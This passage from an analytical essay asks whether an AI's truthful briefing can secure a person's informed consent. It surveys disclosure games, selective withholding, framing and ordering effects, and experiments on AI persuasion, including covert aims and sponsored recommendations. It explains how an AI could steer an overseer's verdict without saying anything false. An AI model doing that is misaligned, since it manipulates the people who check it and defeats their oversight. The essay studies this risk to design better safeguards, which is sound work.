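This would be a very good result for Mara, because she wouldn't need medical training and would only have to trust the AI not to lie. She would tell it that she will assume the worst about anything it doesn't mention. If it didn't mention the death rate, she might assume that one patient in five dies, so an AI trying to get her to agree would tell her that the true figure is one in fifty.

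Scepticism also works in the slot machine case, because Mara would assume that lever 1 pays nothing until the AI showed her otherwise. It is also easy to practise. But the proofs assume a good deal about the buyer's situation, and Mara's differs in several ways.

**Mara's verdict is yes or no.** Milgrom's buyer can buy a little more whenever the news is a little better, so the salesman always gains from proving that his product is slightly better than she thought. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2022) studies what happens when the listener has only a few options. In a case adapted from the paper, a plan's quality is a number between 0 and 1, all values are equally likely, and Mara endorses a plan if she expects its quality to be at least 0.75. With full disclosure, she would endorse a quarter of plans. If the AI instead tells her only that the quality is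 at least 0.5 whenever that is true, the plans in that group average 0.75, so she endorses half of all plans.

This doesn't unravel, because an AI with a plan at 0.9 already gets a yes and gains nothing by proving the higher number, while an AI with a plan at 0.4 can't truthfully claim 0.5. According to Shishkin and colleagues, Titova and Zhang (2025) show in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that when there are two possible responses, a sender can do as well this way as by committing to a disclosure rule in advance.

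Full disclosure is still an equilibrium, and the best one for the listener. Mara could try to bring it about by insisting that she will read "at least 0.5" as exactly 0.5. If the AI believes her, it has to show her at least 0.75 to get a yes. So she can do something about this failure, at least if she is firm and can tell how vague a statement is.

**A buyer can't always take in everything.** Grossman assumes that communicating information costs nothing, but notes that a doctor might have to put a patient through four years of medical school to explain in detail his contribution to the study of ulcers. In Milgrom's version, the buyer can absorb only *k* of the *N* pieces of data, and in one equilibrium the salesman always reports the *k* most favourable. The buyer isn't fooled, because she assumes that everything else is no better than the least favourable item she heard. But she can't tell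 a product whose other data are slightly worse from one whose other data are terrible.

Mara can weigh four facts together, so she would hear the four most flattering of the twelve. She would know that the other eight were less flattering, but she would hear the same four whether the death rate was 2% or 20%.

**She doesn't know what the AI knows.** Grossman's buyers know how large the box is, and they know the seller knows what is in it. Milgrom points out that his buyer can in effect verify the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests modeling a salesman with an unknown number of facts, but doesn't develop the idea.

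*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises papers by Dye, Shin and Wolinsky. In all of them, unravelling fails because the listener is unsure how much evidence the sender has, and the sender can't prove that he has shown all of it. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains the mechanism: some sellers stay silent because they have nothing to report, so sellers with bad enough news can stay silent too and be mistaken for them.

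Suppose half of all treatments like Mara's react badly with the blood-pressure pills she takes, and there is an even chance that the AI has data on whether this one does. An AI that wants a yes reports a clean result and keeps quiet about a bad one. Out of a hundred such cases:

- In 50 the AI has no data and says nothing. Half of these treatments are harmful.
- In 25 it has a clean result and reports it.
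- In 25 it has a bad result and says nothing.

Mara hears nothing in 75 cases, and the treatment is harmful in 50 of them, so silence should raise her estimate of the probability of harm from a half to two thirds. If she had known that the AI always has the data, she could have been certain from its silence that the treatment was harmful. She could still treat every silence as proof of harm, but then she would turn down 25 harmless treatments along with the 50 harmful ones.

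These failures are a matter of degree. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines several classic models into one, in which the sender has a private cost of disclosing that the listener can only guess at. Lower costs lead to more disclosure, and full disclosure is still possible at some positive costs, especially where extreme outcomes are fairly common. But when costs are low, more uncertainty about them makes disclosure less likely. Mara has very little idea what an AI might know about her treatment or why it might leave something out.

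**Mara may not know there is anything to ask.** She can't be suspicious of silence about memory unless she thinks of memory. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper show in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games with Unawareness* that unravelling can fail when the listener has never thought of one dimension of the choice, because she doesn't notice the silence about it and so infers nothing from it.

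Li and Schipper (2017), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, built an experiment around this idea. A seller knows whether a good has quality 2 or 3, and whether it has an extra feature that is useless to the buyer at quality 2. If a buyer who has never heard of the feature learns that the quality is 2, she buys two units and expects a payoff of 16. If the good has the feature, she gets 8, whereas one unit would have given her 14. The theory predicts that the seller will tell her the quality but not mention the feature.

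The experiment's participants played fifteen rounds with quality alone. The feature appeared in the sixteenth, and in one of the two groups only the sellers learned of it. Unravelling was less frequent in that group, as predicted, but the difference was only marginally significant. A later analysis traced the result to buyers who became confused when sellers naively mentioned the feature, which isn't the mechanism in the theory. The theoretical point is still plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly.

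Mara may not be sceptical enough, because people tend to be too trusting even in simple games with one attribute. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin in which players got no immediate feedback on earlier rounds. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, which benefited them because receivers partly overlooked the connection between what a sender knew and whether he spoke. Mara decides only once about an irreversible treatment, so she gets no feedback.

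An AI's breadth of knowledge makes most of these problems worse. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) shows that a listener can be better off with a sender who has one or a few true observations than with an expert who has a vast number but different preferences. This happens when extreme observations are fairly common, because the expert can then always find one that suits him, and the listener learns little from it even after she corrects for his bias. Mara might learn more from a neighbour who has had the treatment than from an AI that can quote any of a million patients.

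### Finding the persuasive facts

The difficulty of finding the right facts may limit selection. With twelve facts, the AI can try every combination, but facts interact, and one that sounds reassuring alone may be alarming next to another.

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, treats this as a problem in computer science. Given a claim *E*, a collection of true facts and a threshold *p*, the problem is to decide whether there is a selection *R* of the facts for which π(*E* | *R*) ≥ *p*, meaning that someone who learned exactly those facts would give the claim at least probability *p*. Wojtowicz proves that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed selection works, but a method that quickly found the answer in every case could also be used to quickly solve a huge family of other problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast general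 method exists.

The printed proof has a gap. It starts from the exact cover problem, which is to find sets that together cover everything without any two overlapping, but it wrongly assumes that if no element belongs to *all* the sets, no two of them overlap. The theorem is still true, because a similar construction works from the set cover problem, which is to decide whether a small number of sets can cover everything. In this construction, each fact rules out some of the ways the plan could be bad and one of the ways it could be good. A persuasive selection then has to rule out the bad possibilities without using too many facts, and finding one is as hard as set cover.

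This applies to any computer, including one running a far more capable AI. If the AI had 300 facts to choose from, there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible selections, and it couldn't count on a shortcut in the hardest cases. But the theorem protects Mara much less than it seems to, for a few reasons.

Wojtowicz's hardness result is about the worst case. He notes that some persuasion is easy. For example, if each fact is a random measurement and the persuader wants the average to look high, the persuader can just report the highest measurements. An AI also doesn't need a method that always works, or the most persuasive selection. Businesses get good answers to NP-complete scheduling problems every day without being able to solve every possible case.

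Mara's limited attention makes the search even easier, because if she can take in only four facts, the AI has to consider only sets of four. There are about 41 billion ways to choose four facts out of a thousand, too many for a person to check but manageable for a computer that can evaluate each set quickly. The search would remain practical even with many more facts.

The difficulty may also hurt Mara more than the AI. Wojtowicz argues that people accept arguments that others supply, even when all the information is public, because checking an argument is easier than finding one. Mara can confirm that the AI's four facts support the treatment, but she has to do her own search to discover that four others would have supported refusing it. The listener in this model also updates on the facts without allowing for somebody having chosen them. A sceptical listener would be harder to persuade,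 for the reasons that Grossman and Milgrom give.

What the theorem does establish is that nobody can guarantee a quick answer to whether a persuasive selection exists. That includes an auditor who wants to certify that no selection of the facts could have led Mara to say yes. (Wojtowicz shows that choosing an interpretation of facts everyone already has is an equivalent problem.)

### Why a good assistant also leaves things out

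An AI that wants exactly what Mara wants would sometimes withhold facts for her benefit. Doing so would break a rule requiring it to show her everything it could, which is the obvious remedy for selection.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that has the same goals as the human it helps. Each of them sees only part of the world, and only the human knows precisely what she wants. An action by the assistant interferes with her observations if another action would have had the same effects and rewards but given her more information.

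In the main example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, software that lets programs run on graphics chips. Of the ten versions, some aren't available, and some of the available ones don't work with her other software. Only the assistant can see which ones are compatible. It can influence her only by hiding versions from the list, and she then picks one to install.

The best assistant hides every incompatible version. If only one of five available versions works, hiding the other four raises the success rate of a user who picks at random from 20% to 100%. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games, every optimal pair of human and assistant strategies requires interference like this. They explain that the assistant knows something the human needs and has no other way to communicate it.

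Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant never has to interfere if it has an unlimited, free channel to the human, or if it knows nothing that she doesn't. They think it will often still have to in practice, because listening takes time and effort and people sometimes misunderstand what an assistant tells them. Both are true of Mara, so the result probably applies to her even though an AI that briefs her has a channel.

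They also find a reason to withhold information that doesn't depend on the assistant knowing more. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. She would learn which is right and by how much from a long manual, but only which is right from a short summary. They assume that she makes more mistakes when the options seem close in value. With the manual, she sometimes has to choose between 1 and 0, and often gets it wrong. With the summary, she always compares an expected 4 with 0. At the error rate they use, she gets 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary.

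That gain is small, and it comes from one particular model of human error. Less comfortably, the same model implies that an assistant can do best by in effect choosing for the human. In simulations with five products, the assistant knew some of their qualities and the human knew others. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five. When she chose more carefully, hiding products also wasted information that only she had, so the best assistant hid fewer.

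If selection were banned and the AI had to recite every study and every rare side effect, Mara would therefore probably make a worse decision than if it gave her a good summary. But a good summary can consist of the same four facts that an AI would pick to get her to agree.

Emmons and colleagues offer a partial solution. If the user knows that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions, she learns more from the shorter list than she would from the full one. They prove that some optimal strategy never interferes in this broader sense, where the human understands the assistant's whole policy and not just a single action. So Mara could let the AI omit facts if it told her the rule it was following, because she would then have accurate beliefs about what its omissions meant. But she also had accurate beliefs about the test that got her to endorse 60% of plans, so she would need to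 consider the rule's purpose as well.

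## Wording and ordering the same facts

Suppose Mara and the AI agree on a rule for which four facts it will tell her, and the AI follows it. The AI can still choose between two accurate wordings of each fact and put the four in any order, so it can give 16 × 24 = 384 different briefings with the same content. A perfectly consistent listener would reach the same verdict whichever briefing they heard. Psychologists have been testing whether real people do since the early 1980s.

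### Lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease likely to kill 600 people. The students chose between two programmes. One group of 152 read about the people each programme would save, and another group of 155 read about the people who would die under it.

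| Version | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody (28%) |
| Lives lost | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die (78%) |

Both groups faced the same choice, because if 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die. The groups differed only in the frame, meaning which of several equivalent descriptions they read. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

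They explain it with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters a little less than the one before. "Saved" makes the reference point 600 deaths, and "die" makes it no deaths. For illustration, suppose saving *n* lives has a value of √*n* and losing them a value of −√*n*. In the "saved" version, the certain option is worth √200 ≈ 14.1 and the gamble 1/3 × √600 ≈ 8.2, so people prefer the certain option. In the "die" version, the certain option is worth −√400 = −20 and the gamble −2/3 × √600 ≈ −16.3, so they prefer the gamble. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities and makes losses count for more than gains. Someone who valued every life equally would be indifferent between the two options in both versions.

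In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman use the term "invariance" for the principle that people are breaking here, which is that a preference between options should not depend on their description. They think this principle is so basic that theories of choice usually assume it without stating it.

An explainer can also change people's choices by presenting decisions separately or combined. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 150 people made two decisions at once. They chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the gamble on the loss were chosen together by 73%. This pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of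 losing $750, so it is $10 better whatever happens. When 86 other people were shown the combined outcomes of each pair, all of them chose the better pair.

Splitting a risk into stages has a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman described a two-stage game to 85 people. Players had a 25% chance of reaching the second stage and otherwise won nothing. Before the game began, they had to choose what the second stage would pay, either a certain $30 or an 80% chance of $45, and 74% chose the $30. Another 81 people chose between the same overall odds stated in one step, a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, and only 42% chose the $30. If a treatment worked for one patient in four, an AI could similarly make it more attractive by telling Mara what the treatment is certain to do for patients who respond.

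### Surgery or radiation

In the best-known medical experiment, *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many people out of 100 would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would have died.

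| | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after treatment / one year / five years | 90 / 68 / 34 | 100 / 77 / 22 |
| Dead after treatment / one year / five years | 10 / 32 / 66 | 0 / 23 / 78 |

Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% of the 247 people who read the survival numbers chose radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read the mortality numbers. They suggest that cutting the immediate risk of death from 10% to 0% seems like a bigger improvement than raising survival from 90% to 100%.

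The effect was no smaller for experienced physicians than for patients. *Puzzle*, a short retelling on a statistics website, reports that 84% of doctors chose surgery after the survival wording and 50% after the mortality wording. (It calls them surgeons, while McNeil and colleagues say physicians.) Medical training, which Mara lacks, therefore doesn't seem to protect people from the effect.

Some of this effect may come from an arithmetic mistake, though. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, point out that the mortality figures are cumulative, so the 32 deaths by one year include the 10 during surgery. A reader who takes each figure as additional deaths would add 10, 32 and 66 and get 108 deaths among 100 patients. Readers are unlikely to make this mistake with the survival figures.

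Macchi and Zulato repeated the experiment with 150 students and found a larger effect than the original. In their repeat, 81.3% chose surgery after the survival wording and 20.0% after the mortality wording. They then clarified the mortality version to say that 10 patients die during treatment, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five years. This time, 73.3% chose surgery after the survival wording and 71.1% after the mortality wording.

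That second result comes from 90 people, 45 for each wording, with 33 choosing surgery in one group and 32 in the other. A sample this small can't rule out a real difference of 15 or even 20 points. There is stronger evidence that people had misread the original. In a further study, 430 people read mortality figures, and 51.8% of those given the cumulative version thought the numbers were wrong, compared with about 11% of those given either of two clearer versions. Support for surgery was 17.0% with the cumulative version and 68.5% with the rewritten one.

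If Macchi and Zulato are right, McNeil's experiment is weaker evidence that people feel differently about the same facts, but the result is still bad for Mara. Half the readers misunderstood the cumulative version, even though every number in it is correct. An AI that could predict such a misunderstanding could use it without breaking a ban on false statements.

### The size of the effect

A clearer layout doesn't remove framing effects in general. *Describing treatment effects to patients*, a systematic review of 40 experiments, found that people were 1.51 times as likely (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 1.64) to prefer surgery to other treatments when outcomes were described in terms of survival rather than mortality. So if half of patients would choose surgery after hearing about deaths, about three quarters would choose it after hearing about survivors.

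The disease problem is itself flawed, because "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, while the description of the gamble gives both its good and its bad outcome. DeKay and Dou (2024) concluded that framing effects result partly from such mismatched descriptions. A follow-up, *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* (DeKay, 2026), tested 1,697 people who closely matched the US population, and still found the effect among the 477 who chose between completely described options. The effect's size, and even its direction, depends on how complete the descriptions are and whether they match.

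These choices are mostly imaginary, but evidence from the pandemic suggests that real danger does not make people less susceptible to framing. *Replicating the “Asian Disease” Framing Paradigm During the 2020 COVID-19 Pandemic* gave the disease problem to 88,181 people between March and May 2020 and found a larger framing effect than in ordinary times. The choice was still hypothetical, but the subject was on people's minds.

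Explainers can't count on positive wording to increase agreement. In *The Effect of How Outcomes Are Framed on Decisions*, a randomised trial on blood-pressure medication, people who read a positive description of the pills' effects over ten years were less willing to take them than people who read a negative one (odds ratio 0.63). At that ratio, if half of those who read the negative version would take the pills, about 39% of those who read the positive version would. Willingness was highest among people who received no information.

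Some well-known wording effects come partly from changes in which facts are given. *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (I.M. Matters, 2011) summarises a survey of doctors and recently hospitalised patients in Geneva. A treatment seemed most beneficial when the researchers gave the relative reduction in deaths and least beneficial when they gave absolute survival rates, and doctors were about as susceptible as patients. A relative reduction leaves out the starting risk, so Mara's AI can truthfully tell her that the treatment halves the risk of dementia whether it cuts that risk from 20% to 10% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. That omission accounts for part of the statement's influence, so a rule about which facts to include could remove some of it.

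### Risks first or benefits first

Four facts have 24 possible orders, but experiments with patients mostly compare two: risks before benefits, and benefits before risks.

For *Presenting risks and benefits to patients*, Bergus, Levin and Elstein (2002) gave 685 people in doctors' waiting rooms a brochure about one of three treatments for narrowed arteries in the neck. Among people who read about aspirin, a low-risk treatment with a small benefit, ratings fell by 10.9 points out of 100 when the risks came last and by 5.2 points when they came first. People who read the risks last were also less likely to consent, with an odds ratio of 2.27, which is large enough to lower consent from 80% to about 64%.

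Bergus and colleagues found no effect of order for the two operations, both of which were high-risk. This is probably the closest of these experiments to Mara's situation, because her treatment is irreversible and can kill her. But with six brochures, only about 114 people read each one, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

*Testing whether decision aids introduce cognitive biases* (Ubel, Smith and colleagues, 2010) did find an order effect, in a decision with higher stakes than taking aspirin. In the trial, 663 women at high risk of breast cancer read about tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent it. Women who learned about the risks first thought more favourably of the drug than women who learned about the benefits first. The difference disappeared among women who also read about the other health risks they faced. But that information added facts to the briefing, so it isn't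 a way to remove the order effect while keeping the facts the same.

In both studies, people seem to have given more weight to what they read last. *"Order effect" in the provision of medication information* found the opposite, with people rating a medication more highly when the positive information came first. One possible mechanism is attention. According to *Understanding the effect of information presentation order* (2018), people who see the risks first spend relatively less time on the benefits. That should make a treatment look worse, which matches the result of the medication study but not those of the other two.

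So order can matter, but these results don't provide a reliable rule for persuading Mara. The earlier example, in which she decides as soon as one side is three facts ahead, assumed that early facts dominate, which the experiments don't support as a general description of people. But an AI wouldn't need a general rule if it could find out which order worked best for people like her.

### What a choice of words reveals

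Macchi and Zulato's work belongs to an approach that studies what listeners infer from the way somebody speaks. In 2006, the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie used this approach to question whether framing effects are irrational.

Sher and McKenzie point out that a speaker's choice between two logically equivalent statements can still be informative. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it was full earlier, so somebody who hears "half empty" has some reason to think it used to be full. They call this information leakage. In medicine, "80% survive" suggests that most patients would die without the operation, while "20% die" suggests that most would live without it. A patient who responds differently to the two may be making a sensible guess about what the doctor knows.

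*Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* argues that logically equivalent frames can't deceive anyone because they contain the same information. This is true of the sentences themselves, but the listener also knows that somebody chose one of them, just as a buyer knows that a seller chose to stay silent.

In *Consent's Been Framed*, Chwang considers another defence of people who respond to frames, which is that a word such as "survival" might temporarily change what they value. He replies that changing one's values because of a word one had just seen would be irrational. That seems right, but it doesn't affect Sher and McKenzie's account, in which the listener changes her beliefs but not her values.

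Leakage can't explain all of these results. In the problem with two simultaneous decisions, most people chose a pair of options that was $10 worse in every case, and no inference about the experimenter could make that a good choice. Leakage also doesn't explain why readers thought 108 patients out of 100 had died. It is more plausibly part of the explanation when the listener is unsure what to do and the speaker is an expert.

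This is Mara's position. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that an honest expert would recommend the treatment. From experience with doctors, she expects those who would recommend it to say "98 in 100 survive" 80% of the time, and those who wouldn't to say this 40% of the time. The rest of the time they say "2 in 100 die". After hearing about survivors, she calculates

P(recommend | "98 in 100 survive") = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3.

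After hearing about deaths, the same calculation gives 1/4. If doctors really do talk like this, she is right to update.

But an AI trying to get her to agree would talk about survivors whether or not the treatment was good for her. She would then learn nothing from its wording, and her estimate should stay at 50%. If she interprets the AI as she would a doctor, her estimate rises to 67% anyway. The AI has in effect told her that an honest expert would recommend the treatment. Because it never said so, she can't ask for the reasons behind the recommendation, and someone who checked the transcript would find only a correct survival rate.

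An AI with no stake in her answer might have picked up doctors' habits from human writing, in which case Mara's inference could be roughly right. Or it might mention survivors because its developers prefer a reassuring tone, in which case the wording wouldn't be evidence of a recommendation. She can't tell which from one sentence. She could ask the AI directly whether it recommends the treatment and why. That would make any recommendation explicit, but she could still misread the numbers or react more strongly to deaths than to survivors.

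Even an accurate hint may be less informative than it seems. The AI proposed the treatment, so she already knows the AI favours it. If she treats the encouraging wording as further evidence, she counts the AI's opinion twice in a decision that was supposed to check that opinion.

### Whose verdict changes

The argument against the clause assumes that different truthful briefings can produce different verdicts, and these experiments show that they can, even when the facts stay the same. Whether Mara is making a mistake or a reasonable inference doesn't affect the argument, because the AI chooses the wording in either case.

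The experiments also set a minimum for how many people this applies to. They compare separate groups, so they can't identify which individuals would have chosen differently had they read the other version. But if the groups were otherwise alike, at least 72 − 22 = 50% of people would choose differently in the two versions of the disease problem, and at least 44 − 18 = 26% would in the lung cancer experiment. If the mortality wording never made anyone switch from radiation to surgery, then 18% would choose radiation whichever version they read, 56% would choose surgery, and the other 26% would choose differently depending on the wording.

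People with a clear preference are the least likely to be in that last group. In the blood-pressure trial, participants rated how much the consequences of taking the pills mattered to them, and these ratings predicted their decisions however the information was worded. An odds ratio of 0.63 lowers a 50% chance of taking the pills to 39%, but a 95% chance only to 92%. If Mara would refuse any irreversible treatment, and the AI has to tell her plainly that this one is irreversible, she will refuse it in all 384 versions.

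The AI doesn't have to know in advance whether she is that firm. If it briefed a thousand people like those in the lung cancer experiment and wanted them to choose surgery, it could give each of them the survival figures. About 560 would have chosen surgery anyway, 180 would still choose radiation, and the other 260 would choose surgery because of the wording.

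## How far AI explanations move people's judgements

Researchers wrote every version in the framing experiments by hand. Much more evidence on explanations written by AI has appeared since 2025. How far these explanations shift opinions depends heavily on the AI's instructions. Accurate summaries by an AI that wasn't told to persuade have shifted opinions slightly, while an AI that argues for a position can shift them a lot. The effect of an AI with a hidden aim has ranged from almost nothing to large, and seems to depend on how much the AI gets to say about the subject.

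### AI told only to inform

Mara's clause asks the AI to inform her, so the most relevant experiments are those in which nobody asked the AI to persuade. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read short accounts of the 1919 Seattle general strike and of student protests in 1968. Some read accounts from Wikipedia, and others read accounts by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which the researchers had told only to act as a historian and teacher. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

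The average score was 3.47 after reading Wikipedia and 3.57 after reading the AI's factually accurate accounts. That difference is 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions are spread). If opinions follow a bell curve and a yes-or-no question splits people about evenly, a shift of this size changes the answers of about 6 people in 100.

This is fairly weak evidence that GPT-4o's ordinary summaries sway people. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, they found no significant effect in any group, and a further analysis moderately supported there being no effect. Wikipedia also isn't a neutral baseline, so one could equally say that it made its readers slightly more conservative.

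Shu and colleagues also had GPT-4o write deliberately liberal and conservative accounts of the same events, again without false statements. Readers averaged 3.67 after the liberal accounts and 3.36 after the conservative ones. Because GPT-4o had instructions to take a side this time, the result doesn't show what it does by default, but it gives a rough idea of how much an AI can shift readers' judgements without saying anything false. The gap is about 0.4 standard deviations, which on the same assumptions would change about 16 answers in 100.

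Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, suggests in PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that the accounts had an effect because few readers knew much about the events. He thinks accounts of the September 11 attacks would probably have had no effect. Mara resembles these readers in that she has no settled opinion about a treatment she has just heard of, but she may have settled opinions about risk.

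Testing Mara on the facts wouldn't reveal this kind of influence. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people who read AI summaries of history did better on knowledge tests than people who read expert blog posts or Wikipedia, even when the AI summaries were slanted. A slanted briefing could therefore leave her better informed than a fair but duller one.

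### Summaries that change what people buy

Some experiments on shopping have found much larger effects. Alessa and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, report that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of a review than after reading the review itself. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people took part, and they said they would buy in 84% of cases after a summary and 52% after an original review. (So the 32% is a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, they were about 62% more likely to buy.)

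However, the researchers chose examples in which the summary had drastically changed the tone of the review, such as from negative to positive. Such changes are rare. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), four models summarised 1,000 reviews of electronics, and between 1.4% and 2.2% of each model's summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. Even if every such summary had the full 32-point effect, this would add less than one purchase per hundred summaries. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which presumably puts buyers off.

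In *Improving User Experience with Personalized Review Ranking and Summarization* (2026), 31% of participants said they would buy after reading unranked reviews, 59% after reading reviews ranked by a system, and 76% after reading personalised summaries. These figures don't measure whether the extra purchases would have been good ones. The summaries might have helped people recognise products that suited them, or they might have left out reasons not to buy.

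In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) took Amazon's AI summaries of reviews for four products, including a camera and a dog leash, and reversed the judgements by hand to create matching positive and negative versions. Their 278 participants first saw a description of each product. Half then read the AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and the rest read the reviews first. Everyone rated the product on a five-point scale after each step.

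On average, the summary moved ratings 0.64 points in its own direction. The effect depended on both slant and order. For a participant whose previous rating was average, their estimates imply these changes:

| | Summary read before the reviews | Summary read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | −1.48 | −0.62 |
| Positive summary | +0.30 | +0.16 |

Positive summaries may have done less because the product descriptions had already made a good impression, leaving less room for ratings to rise.

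When the summary and the reviews conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews. They also consistently ranked the reviews as more helpful, although the summaries sometimes influenced them more. Mara is in a worse position than these shoppers because she hears from the AI first, and if the treatment is new, there may be no independent reviews for her to read afterwards.

### AI told to persuade

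Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how much AI can change people's minds when it is trying to. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

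| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose which proposals to argue for and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Before the second attempt, the researchers let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

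Among people who opposed the proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. This is the result that comes closest to a verdict. Some people would probably have crossed the midpoint just by answering twice, so the AI didn't cause all of these changes.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p, and the AI raised it by 21.3p.

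The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. That restriction changed several things at once, but other evidence also points to the number of claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were.

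The number of *accurate* claims explained less of the variation (75%). Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

In a 2025 study in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues linked persuasion to the density of factual claims. The journalist Sarah Kuta reports that the chatbots that gave the most information in that study also made the most inaccurate claims. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes related experiments in which about one person in ten in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the United States, changed their voting intention after talking to a partisan chatbot. Chatbots instructed not to use facts were far less persuasive.

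Giving someone a lot of information was the most effective method of persuasion in these experiments. That is a problem for an informed-endorsement clause, which depends on people being informed. A ban on false claims would remove some of the AI's material, but accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so an AI with enough true facts on its side might lose very little persuasive power. The experiments didn't test a conversation in which the AI makes 37 claims and divides them fairly between the two sides. That would be much closer to a good briefing and might well move people less.

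Some AI models are also more persuasive than others. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Two explainers with the same instructions could therefore differ in how often people endorse what they explain.

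### AI with a hidden aim

An AI might try to persuade Mara without telling her. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

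Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. (The bell-curve calculation used for the history experiment would have predicted about 14 points, so it may understate how many answers change.)

The two groups differed in how much they heard about the policy as well as in whether the chatbot's aim was open, so the comparison doesn't show that hidden persuasion is weak. People who use a chatbot for recipes and work emails may hardly ever mention economic policy, and the chatbot can't make them discuss it. For this reason, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla think survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) also argues that AI's success at persuasion in studies hasn't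 carried over to the real world.

Most voters can avoid a conversation about economic policy. The clause takes that protection away from Mara, because she can't endorse the treatment without hearing the briefing.

Hidden aims can have a large effect when the conversation is about the decision itself. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, using either a search engine or an AI agent. The researchers had secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, and found that persuasion by the AI nearly tripled the rate at which people picked one of these.

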